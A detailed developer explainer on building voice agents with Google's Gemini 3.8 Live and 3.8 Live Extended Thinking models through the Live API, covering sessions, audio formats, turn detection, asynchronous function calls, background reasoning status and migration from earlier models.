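# Developer access to Gemini 3.8 Live, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

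## How voice agents and Google's Live API work

On 15 September 2026 Google released two models for spoken conversation, Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented them as the company's most advanced models for live dialogue. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026), published the same day for developers, also covered Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-to-text model released on 26 August. Google's release notes for the Gemini API, the interface through which outside programs use its models, list all three as generally available, the company's label for models stable enough for production use.

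A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation and can carry out tasks during it, such as looking up an order. Developers connect these programs to the two Live models through the Live API, Google's interface for streaming audio, video and text to a Gemini model and receiving its replies over one open connection.

### Two ways to answer a spoken question

Suppose a customer calls a shop and asks in an irritated voice, "Has my order shipped yet?" In the older design, called a cascade, three models handle the question in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribes it, a language model writes an answer to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model reads the answer aloud. Each handover adds delay. The transcript cannot be final until the software detects that the customer has stopped speaking, the language model cannot answer until it receives the words, and the text-to-speech model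 cannot start until it has at least the beginning of the answer. Engineers can overlap the stages by passing on partial results, but some delay remains. Saboo and Akil (2025), in *A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI*, blame this pipeline for the awkward gaps in older voice systems.

Transcription removes the customer's irritation. The transcript reads "Has my order shipped yet?" whether the customer was cheerful or furious, and the language model receives only that text. The text-to-speech model at the end of the cascade therefore has no basis for using an apologetic tone.

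An audio-to-audio model takes in speech and produces speech directly, which removes both handovers. It receives the customer's question as sound, including any irritation in the voice. The Live API also keeps the earlier part of the conversation as audio rather than as a transcript, which, according to Google's *Live API best practices*, preserves its tone. Saboo and Akil also credit the design with calming tense support calls, but they were introducing their employer's product and offer demonstrations rather than measurements.

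The change of design does not remove all delay. The software still has to establish that the customer has finished speaking, and looking up the order takes time, as does any reasoning the model does before it replies. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* gives response times for an earlier Google model of 0.96 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.98 seconds at a high one. The slower setting scored 95.9 percent on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, and the faster one scored 70.5 percent. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, describes latency as the problem Google set out to address with the September models, which can reason and call other software while the conversation continues.

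Cascades are still in use. On 22 September, a week after the Live release, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, a text-to-speech model that it recommends for real-time cascades among other uses. A cascade passes text between its stages, which a developer can check or edit before anyone hears it. The developer can also replace one model without changing the others.

Google began moving to audio-to-audio models before the September release. In December 2025 it updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which Google's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* describes as better at complex workflows and following instructions. Google then released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on 26 March 2026, which Fortin and Schaeff (2026) announced in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. Google now classes the March model as a legacy preview and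 recommends moving to Gemini 3.8 Live.

### A session from opening to close

A session is one continuous Live API connection, with its settings and its record of the conversation so far. To start one, the developer's program opens a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions, and identifies itself with an access key. The first message must contain the settings, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini Live API using WebSockets*. The settings specify the model, audio as the reply format, and a system instruction, which gives standing written directions such as "You answer calls for a shoe shop." They also list any functions that the program can run at the model's request.

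The program should then wait until the server confirms the setup. According to Google's *Live API*, the technical reference for these messages, the settings stay fixed while the connection is open. A program can change settings other than the model by pausing and resuming the session. On Google's service for business customers, a program can apparently also update the system instruction mid-session, since Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions* includes instructions for doing so.

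Next the program streams the microphone's sound. The Live API uses raw PCM, which is uncompressed audio: a plain series of numbers, each recording the height of the sound wave at one instant. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* sets these formats:

| Stream | Format |
|---|---|
| Audio to the model | Raw 16-bit PCM, little-endian, natively 16,000 samples per second |
| Audio from the model | Raw 16-bit PCM, little-endian, 24,000 samples per second |
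| Video to the model | Separate images such as JPEG or PNG, at most one per second |
| Text from the model | Only as a transcript of the spoken reply |

The server converts other input rates if the program declares them, although Google's best-practice guide recommends converting to 16,000 Hz before sending. At that rate, a second of sound is 32,000 bytes. The guide also recommends sending chunks of 20 to 40 milliseconds, or 640 to 1,280 bytes, while the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) suggests 50 to 100 milliseconds to balance speed and overhead. The choice among these sizes matters less than avoiding a long buffer, because a program that collects a full second of sound before sending it adds up to a second to every reply. The program also keeps sending while it waits for an answer, because the server processes speech as it arrives.

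The server sends replies as chunks of audio, which it produces faster than they play, so the program queues them for playback. If the developer turns on transcripts in the settings, the server also sends text of what each side said. A single message can contain both audio and text, so code that reads only the first part will lose the rest. The transcript of the caller's words travels separately, and Google does not guarantee its order relative to other messages, so captions need some care. Other messages mark when the model has finished generating and when its turn is over.

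When the customer interrupts, the server by default cancels the rest of the reply as soon as it detects speech, and sends a message marking the interruption. The program has to stop playback and empty its queue immediately, or audio that has already arrived will keep playing over the customer. The session's record keeps only what the server sent before the interruption, but that can include words the customer never heard, because audio arrives faster than it plays. For example, if the reply was "It shipped on Monday, and your refund will arrive on Friday," and the customer broke in after "Monday," the record may still include the part about the refund, and the model may later respond as if the customer had heard it.

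A developer can set a voice agent to keep talking when someone interrupts. Saboo and Akil describe a demonstration in which an AI adviser sits in on a business meeting, with this setting used so that people don't accidentally cut off its advice.

The program closes the connection when the call is over. The server can also end the session, but it first sends a GoAway notice with the time remaining.

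### Function calling

The model has no direct access to the shop's order database. Function calling lets it have the developer's program run a named function and return the result. The settings give each function's name, purpose and required information. When the customer asks about the order, the server sends the program a request such as "run the order lookup with number 4417," labelled with an identifier. The program runs the lookup on its own machines and returns the result with the same identifier, and the model uses it to answer aloud. If the lookup fails, the program can return the error instead, so that the agent can tell the customer.

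The developer's code carries out every action, so it can check or refuse a request first. This matters most when callers interrupt. The server then discards pending function calls and sends their identifiers to the program, but the program may already have carried out one of them, such as issuing a refund. Google's message reference leaves it to the program to try to undo such effects.

A slow function can also leave the caller listening to silence. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes how to avoid this by letting the conversation continue while the function runs.

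### Tokens and time limits

Models process text, audio and images in units called tokens, and Google bills by the token. A text token is a word or part of one. An audio token covers about 40 milliseconds of sound, since Google puts the rate at about 25 tokens per second, or about 1,500 per minute of speech. The model processes the accumulated conversation again at every turn, so later turns use more tokens and cost more than early ones.

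The context window is the number of tokens a session can hold. Unless the developer turns on compression, Google limits audio-only sessions to 15 minutes and sessions with audio and video to 2 minutes. According to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, both limits result from a context window of 128,000 tokens.

The token counts don't support this for audio. At 25 tokens per second, fifteen minutes of audio comes to 22,500 tokens, and doubling that to allow for the model's own speech still fills only about a third of the window. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer also reported uncompressed sessions of 27 and 51 minutes with a Gemini 2.5 model. A single report about an older model is weak evidence, and the safe course is to plan for 15 minutes without relying on the server to end the session then.

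The connection itself has a shorter limit of around 10 minutes, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*, so a 12-minute phone call needs a second connection even though it is well inside the session limit. According to Firebase, the warning comes about 60 seconds before the connection closes. To carry the conversation over, the program turns on session resumption in its settings, saves the codes the server periodically sends, and sends back the latest one when it reconnects. A code stays valid for two hours after the session ends. The server issues no usable code while the model is generating a reply or running a function call, so a program that reconnects during that time loses some of the conversation.

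Compression removes the session limit by discarding the oldest material, except the system instruction, once the record reaches a chosen size. Google's example settings trigger compression at 25,000 tokens and keep 8,000. At 25 tokens per second, that cuts about 17 minutes of audio to the latest five and a half. An order number that the customer gave at the start of the call would be lost unless the program had saved it elsewhere. Each compression also briefly delays the next reply, which is a reason not to set the trigger too low.

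### When has the caller finished?

Voice activity detection (VAD) means deciding from the sound when a person starts and stops speaking. In a Live API session it determines when the model replies and what counts as an interruption.

By default, the server handles this detection. The setting with the most effect is the length of silence that ends a turn. The default is about 800 milliseconds, and Google recommends 500 to 800. At 100 or 200 milliseconds, ordinary pauses for breath split a sentence into fragments, which makes both the transcript and the reply worse. At 2,000 or more, the caller notices the wait. However, a sample configuration in the same guide sets the silence to 100 milliseconds, so a developer who copies it can expect the fragments that Google warns about.

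Google's documentation also gives conflicting definitions of a setting named prefixPaddingMs. The capabilities guide defines it as the amount of earlier sound to include once speech begins, so a larger value protects the start of a word. The message reference defines it as the length of speech required before the server registers that someone has started talking, so a larger value could make the server miss a quick "yes." Developers will have to test which definition is correct.

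The developer can instead turn off server detection and have the client (the program on the developer's side) mark the start and end of speech. This suits a push-to-talk button, where no detection is necessary. But the server then no longer adds the sound from just before the start signal, so the client has to include it. The server also acts on the end signal immediately, however brief the silence was. Google advises clients to wait for at least 500 milliseconds of silence before sending the end signal.

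In a hybrid form, the server detects the start of speech and the client detects the end. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that this form was added to the capabilities guide on 5 August 2026. The server keeps the sound from just before speech starts. When the client signals the end, the server finalises the turn without waiting through its usual period of silence. If the client misses the end, the server's own detection closes the turn a little later. A client that signals the end too early can still cut people off.

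A caller reading out a phone number shows why it is hard to detect the end of a turn. The caller says "five five five, zero one," pauses for a second and a half to find the right piece of paper, and continues with "four two." With the server's default setting, the turn ends 0.8 seconds into the pause and the model starts responding to only five digits. When the caller resumes, the server treats it as an interruption and cancels the reply. Both fragments remain in the session's record and the model may put them together, but the exchange has confused the caller. Raising the silence setting to two seconds would cover this pause, but it would also add a two-second wait after every "yes" and "no" in the call. The program can't raise it for this question alone because the settings are fixed while the connection is open.

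Client-side detection handles this case better because the developer's code can adjust to what the agent has just asked. It can allow three seconds of silence after a request for a phone number and half a second everywhere else. However, the developer has to build and tune a reliable detector.

In the hybrid form, a signal from the client can shorten the server's wait but not lengthen it, so with default settings the server would still close the turn after 0.8 seconds of silence. A developer could raise the server's wait to two or three seconds and have the client end ordinary turns early, holding back its signal only while the caller reads out a number. This is inferred from Google's description of the hybrid form and would need testing with real callers.

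Careful function descriptions limit the damage when detection fails. Google recommends stating the exact condition for each call, and its example function creates a client profile only after the caller has given a full name, date of birth and state. A developer could similarly instruct the model to wait for all seven digits of the phone number before any lookup, and the developer's code can count the digits before running one.

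## Gemini 3.8 Live, the default model for conversation

In its release notes, Google calls Gemini 3.8 Live "the default option for most low-latency voice agent experiences". This is a recommendation; the Live API doesn't pick the model automatically, so a program has to request it by its code, gemini-3.8-live. Google recommends the other September model, Extended Thinking, for agents that need more background reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*, the product page for both models, recommends 3.8 Live for high-volume deployments that need to keep costs low.

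The release notes name three features of the model: interleaved reasoning, asynchronous function calling by default, and client content updates throughout a session.

### Interleaved reasoning

When a language model reasons, it generates intermediate steps that the caller doesn't hear. In Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, developers set the amount of reasoning with thinkingLevel, which ranges from minimal to high. The default is minimal because more reasoning delays the reply.

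Gemini 3.8 Live has no such setting. Google promises dialogue "without reasoning delays" and calls the reasoning interleaved, but neither the release notes nor the capabilities guide explains how it works. The word suggests that the model reasons in short stretches between pieces of speech or function calls, instead of finishing its reasoning before it speaks. If so, an agent could say "You ordered two pairs" and, while that sentence plays, work out which pair the customer can still return.

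The developer's code doesn't need to send or handle anything for thinking, but it must leave thinkingLevel out of the settings, so developers can't control the level. A team that runs 3.1 Flash Live at its high setting has no equivalent on 3.8 Live and may also want to try Extended Thinking, which accepts low, medium and high.

### Function calls that run during the conversation

When Gemini 3.1 Flash Live requests a function, it doesn't respond again until the program returns the result. Gemini 3.8 Live continues the conversation by default while the function runs. The setting for this behaviour is NON_BLOCKING, and a developer who wants the model to wait can mark a function BLOCKING instead.

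Asynchronous calling was available before the September release. Google's *Tool use with Live API* lists it as an option for Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, so 3.8 Live restores a feature that developers lost when they moved to 3.1.

The developer's program also has to avoid waiting for slow functions to finish. Google Cloud warns that if the part of the program that receives messages stops for a ten-second search, the connection freezes, regardless of the model's capabilities. The program should run slow functions in a background task while it keeps reading messages, but it can run instant lookups directly.

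Here is how a call to the shoe shop might go, with invented times:

| Time | On the call | In the developer's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The caller asks, "Where is order 4417?" | Streams the audio |
| 1 s | The model requests the order lookup | Starts the lookup in the background and sends a text telling the model to say that it is checking |
| 2 s | The agent says, "I'm checking that order now." | Lookup still running |
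| 4 s | The caller asks, "Are you open on Sunday?" | Lookup still running |
| 6 s | The agent starts to answer from its system instruction: "Yes, from ten until four." | Lookup finishes, and the program returns "order 4417, shipped Monday" |
| 8 s | The agent finishes, then adds, "Your order shipped on Monday." | Nothing left to do |

The text message at one second follows Google Cloud's advice. Callers who hear nothing tend to say "hello?", and those extra prompts can lead the model to request the same function again.

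At six seconds, the program has to use a field named scheduling to choose how the model treats the result. The table assumes WHEN_IDLE, which makes the model finish the current exchange first. With INTERRUPT, the model would announce the shipment at once. In Google Cloud's sample dialogue for this policy, it never goes back to the caller's other question. SILENT adds the result to the conversation's record without an announcement, so the agent can use it if the caller asks. Google Cloud advises keeping INTERRUPT for critical alerts. It also warns that the model sometimes talks about a function marked SILENT anyway, and suggests explicitly forbidding this in the system instruction or, for functions whose outcome the model doesn't need, returning no result.

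Developers should test this field before relying on it, because Google's instructions are inconsistent about how to write it. Google Cloud's page places it beside the result, but the code in Google's tool guide places it inside the result, where the server might treat it as ordinary data. The most urgent policy is written INTERRUPT on both pages but INTERRUPTED in the newer capabilities guide.

An agent that can talk while a function runs may talk too much. In the thread *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call* on the forum of LiveKit, whose software many voice agents run on, a developer asked how to make function calls synchronous. A reply said that Gemini 2.5 Live could speak again after an asynchronous function finished, and suggested 3.1 Flash Live because it waits for the function to finish. On 3.8 Live, a developer with this problem could mark the function BLOCKING or return its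 result as SILENT.

### When the caller changes the request

Google Cloud's sample dialogues don't include a customer correcting a number during the call, for example, by saying "Sorry, I meant 4471" four seconds in. Their callers book a flight and then ask what time it is in New York, which has no effect on the booking.

The result depends largely on whether the agent is speaking at that moment. If the customer interrupts while the agent is saying "I'm checking that order now," the pending lookup is canceled. The program can stop work on it, and the model can request a new lookup for order 4471.

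If the agent has already finished its sentence, there is no speech to interrupt, so the older lookup probably won't be cancelled. Two lookups are then running, and either could finish first. If the older one returns only "shipped Monday," the agent may read that out, and the customer will assume it refers to 4471.

The cancellation rule is also awkward for asynchronous calling in general. Google Cloud describes functions as independent of conversation turns, but under the rule in Google's capabilities guide, a customer who interrupts the agent to ask about Sunday opening could cancel a lookup they still want. The guide makes no exception for non-blocking calls. Until testing settles the point, a program should act on any cancellation it receives but not depend on receiving one whenever the caller changes their mind.

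This suggests a few precautions, which are inferences from the documentation and not Google's advice. Every result should include the order number so that the model can match it to the right question. If a second lookup starts before the first has finished, the program can return the older result as SILENT. It shouldn't discard that result, because the customer may have said "and 4471 as well," and the program can't tell from the function requests whether the customer was adding an order or correcting a number. The model receives the customer's speech, which does show the difference, so the developer could also give it a function that cancels a lookup, with instructions to use it only when the customer corrects a number.

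Google Cloud says there is a small chance that the model will request the same function twice, and suggests ignoring the repeat while the first call is pending. A filter for these repeats has to compare order numbers as well as function names. Otherwise, it would discard the lookup for 4471 as a repeat of the lookup for 4417.

The worst outcome of a lookup is usually a confusing answer, but a refund on the wrong order costs money. BLOCKING doesn't prevent this, because the program may issue the refund before the customer notices the mistake. The agent should read back the order number and get a "yes" before the model requests the refund.

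### Client content updates

A voice agent often needs information that nobody says aloud. For example, a customer may add boots to their basket on the shop's website during the call. Client content updates let the program add this information to the session's record as text.

Each message has a role, user or model, so a program can restore both sides of an earlier conversation. For a long history, Google recommends sending a single summary to save space in the context window. The messages are recorded in the order the program sends them. A program can also send text the same way it sends live audio, which takes effect faster but doesn't guarantee the order.

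If the turn_complete field is true, the model responds, and any reply in progress stops unconditionally. A program that reported each change to the basket this way would repeatedly interrupt its own agent. Setting the field to false adds the information without requesting a reply, which is better for background facts.

These updates could also repair two problems described earlier. When compression deletes the start of a long call, the program can put the order number back. If a caller interrupts before hearing about a refund but the record still includes that part of the agent's reply, the program can add a note that the caller missed it. Google's *Gemini Live API Development Skill* (2026), a set of instructions for AI coding assistants, describes the feature as a way to "inject and update" turns. But the method in the capabilities guide only adds messages, so a correction has to follow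 the mistaken entry rather than replace it.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether this feature is new. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* says that the older model accepts client content only as opening history, and only with an extra setting; later text must go through the live route. But the comparison table in the capabilities guide lists full-session support for both models. The restriction on 3.1 is probably real, because the older model's page is more specific and the release notes present full-session updates as a feature of 3.8 Live.

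### Images, languages and background talk

The model can view what the caller shows it as a series of still images. At the maximum rate of one image per second, the latest image may be up to a second old. This is fast enough when a customer holds up a shoe with a split sole, but the model can miss a quick gesture made between images. The mediaResolution setting changes how many tokens each image uses, so developers can balance detail against cost, but it doesn't affect audio.

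Google lists 99 supported languages for the Live API, but Chinese (Simplified and Traditional) and Portuguese (Brazilian and European) each appear twice, so there are 97 distinct languages. The model chooses the language of its reply automatically, and the developer can't set a language code. A customer can therefore start in English and switch to Spanish without the program changing anything. If a shop's staff can only follow up in English, the developer may want to ask for English replies in the system instruction. The developer chooses the voice from those Google offers with its text-to-speech models.

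Callers also talk to other people, as when a customer on the phone to a shoe shop turns away to tell a child, "Put your shoes on." Google DeepMind advertises that its live models can distinguish direct engagement from background chatter and stay silent when appropriate. The capabilities guide describes a related option, proactive audio, which lets the model leave irrelevant speech unanswered. Developers have to select the v1beta version of the API and turn the option on. Google doesn't support proactive audio on 3.1 Flash Live and doesn't mention it in its comparison of the models, so developers should check that it works on 3.8 Live.

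With the default settings, the remark to the child can count as an interruption and stop the agent mid-sentence, even if the agent then correctly decides not to respond to it. Testing with a television on in the room would show how often this happens.

Google DeepMind also says the model handles phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses reliably and accurately, but the product page gives no error rate. Google already advertised "numeric precision" for 3.1 Flash Live. Developers still need their own checks, because one wrong digit can bring up another customer's order, and a misheard email address can look valid. The agent can read the details back to the customer. If the customer has the shop's website open, typing the address there is even safer, and the program can pass it to the model as client content.

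### Limits and tools

| | Gemini 3.8 Live | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video |
| Output | Audio, with an optional text transcript | Audio, with an optional text transcript |
| Input token limit | 128k | 131,072 |
| Output token limit | 64k | 65,536 |
| Control over reasoning | None | Four levels, minimal by default |
| Function calls | Asynchronous by default, blocking optional | Blocking only |

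The token limits are almost certainly the same for both models, since 131,072 is 128 times 1,024 and 65,536 is 64 times 1,024. A voice agent is unlikely to reach the output limit, because 64,000 tokens at 25 tokens per second is more than 40 minutes of uninterrupted speech.

Function calling is the only tool that Google's capabilities guide explicitly documents for 3.8 Live. For other tools, the closest available reference is Google's list for 3.1 Flash Live. That model can ground its answers in Google Search, which means it looks up current information before answering, and a session can combine search with the developer's own functions. It can't use Google Maps, run code, search uploaded files or open web addresses supplied by the developer. It also lacks structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed data format, and caching, which stores repeated input for reuse. Developers should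 check that search works on 3.8 Live before they build on it. They can supply most of the missing tools themselves, for instance by writing a function that gets the distance to the nearest shop from a map service.

### Moving from 3.1 Flash Live

Two edits are unavoidable. The program has to replace gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview with gemini-3.8-live, and it has to delete thinkingLevel from its settings.

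Function calling needs the most attention because old code may run without errors but behave differently. Code written for 3.1 Flash Live could rely on the conversation pausing while it fetched a result. On 3.8 Live, the caller may change the subject, correct the order number or trigger a second function call before the result arrives. A cautious team could mark every function BLOCKING at first, check that the agent behaves as before, and then make the slow lookups non-blocking one at a time. Refunds and other actions that are hard to undo can stay blocking.

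Client content should need less work. Programs that send text by the live route can keep doing so, and those that need a reliable order can switch to client content. Code that switches should set turn_complete explicitly, because a true value abruptly ends the agent's speech.

A program that already reads every part of each server message will keep working, but developers moving straight from Gemini 2.5 will have to add code to do this. Developers whose programs use video should also check which images count towards each turn. With 3.1 Flash Live, Google changed the default to include every image, even those sent while nobody was speaking, and advised developers to send images only during speech to avoid extra cost. This is still a sensible way to save money on 3.8 Live, whichever default applies.

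The move to 3.1 also required developers to remove affective dialogue, an option that adapts the agent's manner to the caller's tone. Google again gives instructions for it in the capabilities guide, using the same v1beta version as proactive audio, but doesn't name the models that accept it. The quickest way to find out whether it makes any difference is to test it with a caller who sounds irritated.

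Teams that reach the Live API through another company's software can use asynchronous calls and mid-session updates only once that software passes the new settings to the API. In March, Fortin and Schaeff recommended partners such as LiveKit and Pipecat for large-scale applications that need WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video in browsers.

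## Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which reasons while it speaks

A model that reasons longer tends to answer hard questions better, but a caller hears the extra time as silence. The Decoder's figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live showed both effects, and LiveKit describes the same trade-off in *Gemini Live API*, its guide to using Google's voice models with its software.

Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking talks during its long reasoning instead of staying silent. Google DeepMind advertises that the model "narrates its progress in real time". The answer may take just as long, but the caller knows that the agent is working on it.

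### Background reasoning

In background reasoning, the model reasons while the spoken conversation continues. Extended Thinking can say a sentence, end its turn, keep reasoning and then speak again without any prompt. Gemini 3.8 Live, which uses interleaved reasoning, stays quiet after its turn until the caller or the program sends something.

Asynchronous functions run on the developer's machines, where the program can track and stop them. Background reasoning runs on Google's servers, and the program gets no identifier for it. Google's message reference lists no request for stopping it or checking its progress. One call can involve both, such as when the model looks up an order while reasoning about the shop's refund rules.

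Google published a guide to the feature, "Thinking in the Live API", on the day of the release. According to Tech Dev Notes, it covers background reasoning, conversational fillers, a status field named interaction_status, and the choice between the two Live models.

### One question, several turns

Suppose the shoe shop sells the second pair at half price. A customer bought a black pair listed at $80 and a brown pair listed at $60, paid $110, and wants to return the black pair. Under the shop's rules, the brown pair goes back to its full price of $60, so the refund is $50, but an agent that answers too quickly might offer the black pair's list price of $80.

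With Extended Thinking the call could go as follows. The times and wording are invented.

| Time | On the call | From the server | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | "What do I get back if I return the black pair?" | Nothing yet | Stream the audio |
| 1 s | "Let me work that out." | Audio | Play it |
| 3 s | Silence | End of turn, status IN_PROGRESS | Keep the connection open and keep listening |
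| 5 s | "I'm checking how the half-price offer affects your refund." | Audio, then end of turn, status IN_PROGRESS | Play it and keep waiting |
| 11 s | "You'd get 50 dollars back, because the brown pair returns to full price." | Audio | Play it |
| 16 s | Silence | End of turn, status IDLE | Treat the question as finished |

"Let me work that out" is a filler phrase that acknowledges the request but gives the caller no information about the answer. The sentence about the half-price offer is a spoken progress report. Wheatley attributes cues such as "let me check that" to both September models, so a filler alone doesn't show that a model is reasoning in the background.

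The program has to rely on the status, which the server always sends with turnComplete, the field that marks the end of the model's turn. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, IN_PROGRESS means the server is still processing the user's input or reasoning in the background, and more output may follow. IDLE means it has finished both. Google Cloud has deprecated another value, REQUIRES_ACTION, and tells developers to use IDLE instead.

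While the status is IN_PROGRESS, the program should keep reading messages and streaming the microphone. It shouldn't hang up because the line is quiet, or ask whether the caller needs anything else. If the caller has a screen, the program can show that the agent is working. At IDLE, it can save the exchange, show that the agent is ready, and start any timer it uses for silent callers. Neither message reference gives a maximum time for the reasoning, so the program needs its own limit, after which it might play a recorded apology and offer to call back.

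The server sends the status only at the end of a turn, and may delay it until the estimated end of playback. So when the audio of "Let me work that out" arrives, the program can't yet determine whether it is filler or the whole answer. The message references list no field that labels a sentence as one or the other.

Code written for other Live models can fail with Extended Thinking. One of Google's JavaScript samples collects messages until it receives turnComplete and then closes the session. That works with 3.8 Live, which the sample uses. If a developer changed only the model code, the agent would say something like "Let me work that out" and the session would close before it answered.

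Both of Google's message references still define turnComplete as a sign that the model will generate more only after a new message from the client, which contradicts the meaning of IN_PROGRESS. But the capabilities guide warns that turnComplete doesn't mean the session is idle when asynchronous reasoning is active, so developers should follow the status.

The server may report IDLE before the caller has an answer. The name REQUIRES_ACTION suggests that Google once used that status when the server was waiting for the developer's program, perhaps for a function result. If the server now reports IDLE instead, it could do so while a function such as an order lookup is still running. The program should therefore keep its own list of unfinished functions and check it along with the server's status.

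### Thinking settings

Developers set the amount of reasoning with thinkingLevel, which accepts low, medium and high. Extended Thinking doesn't accept minimal, the default on 3.1 Flash Live, so a team moving from that model may have to choose a new value. The capabilities guide doesn't give a default for Extended Thinking. LiveKit Inference, which runs models for LiveKit's customers, defaults to low, but Google's default could differ, so setting the level explicitly is safer.

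The guide also gives no response times for the three levels. A developer could start at low, then retry the questions the agent gets wrong at medium and high. The time until the agent starts speaking is worth measuring separately from the time until it gives the answer, because a higher level could lengthen only the second.

Like other session settings, the level stays fixed until the program pauses and resumes the session. To switch from 3.8 Live to Extended Thinking during a call, the program must start a new session and send a summary of the conversation so far as client content.

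The includeThoughts setting turns on thought summaries, which Google's *Gemini thinking* describes as giving insight into the model's internal reasoning. Without them, a program receives only the final output. LiveKit's plugin leaves the model's thoughts out of its transcripts. The server's usage reports can include a count of reasoning tokens, which helps show how much a higher thinking level adds to the bill.

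The guide's Python examples for these settings produce a syntax error because they are missing a comma after the line that selects audio output.

### Less control over functions

Extended Thinking runs every function asynchronously and has no blocking mode. It also doesn't support the scheduling field that programs use to set when 3.8 Live announces a result.

This affects refunds most. Without BLOCKING, the caller can keep talking and change their mind while the refund goes through. One precaution is to use one function to prepare a refund and another to issue it. The developer's code can then refuse to issue any refund it hasn't prepared, and the system instruction can require the model to get a "yes" from the caller between the two steps.

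The program also can't return an outdated lookup as SILENT. It could instead add a note to the result, such as "The caller has since corrected this order number. Do not read this out," though the model may not always follow it.

### When the caller speaks during the reasoning

Callers often respond to a filler phrase, for example by saying "Okay, thanks" after the agent says "Let me work that out." By default, speaking over a reply cancels whatever the model is generating, but Google's description of interruptions doesn't mention background reasoning. If reasoning counts as generation, the caller's "okay" could cancel a refund calculation that the model would otherwise finish and deliver a few seconds later.

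Messages from a program may interrupt reasoning in a Live API session. Tech Dev Notes reports that in September Google added a warning to its guide for a robotics model that uses the same API, saying that messages sent on a blind timer can interrupt reasoning in progress. Extended Thinking is a different model and may behave differently.

A short test would help settle this. The tester asks the refund question, says "okay" over the filler and then stays silent. An interrupted turn also ends with turnComplete, so it should carry a status. IDLE with no answer would mean the reasoning was lost. IN_PROGRESS is harder to interpret, since the server might only be processing the "okay." A correct answer a few seconds later, though, would show the agent had recovered. The tester should then repeat the call and say "okay" in the silence after the filler, when there is no speech to interrupt.

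If the reasoning is lost when the caller interrupts, the developer can select NO_INTERRUPTION, which stops the caller's speech from cutting off the model's response. This might also protect the reasoning, although Google doesn't promise that it will. The caller couldn't stop a long answer, however, and the setting would apply to the whole connection.

The program can cause the same problem by sending a client content message. According to both message references, any such message interrupts current generation, but the capabilities guide says this only happens when turn_complete is set to true. If the customer adds socks to their basket while the agent is working out the refund, the program should wait until the status returns to IDLE before sending that update.

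The caller may ask a second question, such as "Do you have the black ones in a wider fit?", while the model is still working on the refund. The documentation doesn't specify whether the model can reason about both questions at once, or which it answers first. After the agent answers the question about width, IN_PROGRESS probably means that the model is still working on the refund, but the program can't confirm this because the status describes the whole session. If the next status is IDLE and nobody has mentioned the refund, the model has probably dropped the refund question.

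A developer can reduce the confusion by instructing the model to name the subject of each delayed answer, as in "Your refund would be 50 dollars." The model could also call a function that records the amount before stating it. The call would identify which question the model had answered, and the program could compare the amount with the shop's own calculation.

The most serious misunderstanding occurs when a caller mistakes a progress report for the answer. If the agent says "You paid 80 dollars for the black pair" while it is still reasoning, the caller may take this as a promise of $80 and hang up. The system instruction should forbid amounts, dates and decisions in progress reports. If the program had last received IN_PROGRESS when the caller hung up, it can also flag the call so that the shop emails the correct figure.

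Developers who use GPT-Live, OpenAI's rival voice model, face a similar problem. *Managing GPT-Live sessions* recommends tracking the transcript, the audio played so far and the progress of background tasks separately, so that an app can show both what the assistant is saying and what work is still running. Tracking these separately also suits Extended Thinking, although the status it reports is much less detailed than a list of tasks.

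The connection may also reach its time limit while the model is reasoning. The server doesn't issue a usable resumption code while the model is generating a reply, and Google doesn't specify whether the same is true during background reasoning. When the closing notice arrives during IN_PROGRESS, the program should wait for IDLE before reconnecting, if the remaining time allows. If it has to reconnect sooner, it should be ready to send the question again.

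### Do progress reports reflect the reasoning?

"I'm checking how the half-price offer affects your refund" sounds like a description of what the model is calculating. Google DeepMind promises this narration on its product page but gives no evidence that it matches the reasoning, and the capabilities guide doesn't explain how the model produces it. The model may be drawing on its reasoning so far, or it may be composing a plausible sentence from the caller's question, and the caller couldn't tell which. A filler spoken in the first second can reflect very little of the reasoning, because the model has only just started.

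Developers can easily check some reports. When the agent says it is looking up an order, the program's log shows whether the model requested the lookup. For reports about reasoning alone, developers can compare the narration with the thought summaries. A clear mismatch would count against the narration, but a match would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the summary condenses the reasoning and could leave out the same things.

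A better test is to ask the refund question twice, once with the half-price offer in the system instruction and once without it. The progress reports should change along with the answer. If the agent claims to be checking an offer that doesn't exist, its reports don't depend on the reasoning. Progress reports are useful for keeping callers on the line, but until a developer has run tests like these, a shop shouldn't keep them as its record of why it refused a refund.

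### Which of the two models to use

Google recommends Extended Thinking over the default model only "when higher background reasoning is required", and Google DeepMind recommends it for difficult tasks with several steps. Neither gives a threshold for switching models, so developers have to find one by testing on their own calls.

| | Gemini 3.8 Live | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|
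| Control over reasoning | None | Low, medium or high |
| Sign that the model has finished | turnComplete | turnComplete with status IDLE |
| Function calls | Asynchronous by default, blocking optional | Asynchronous only |
| Control over when the model announces results | Yes | No |

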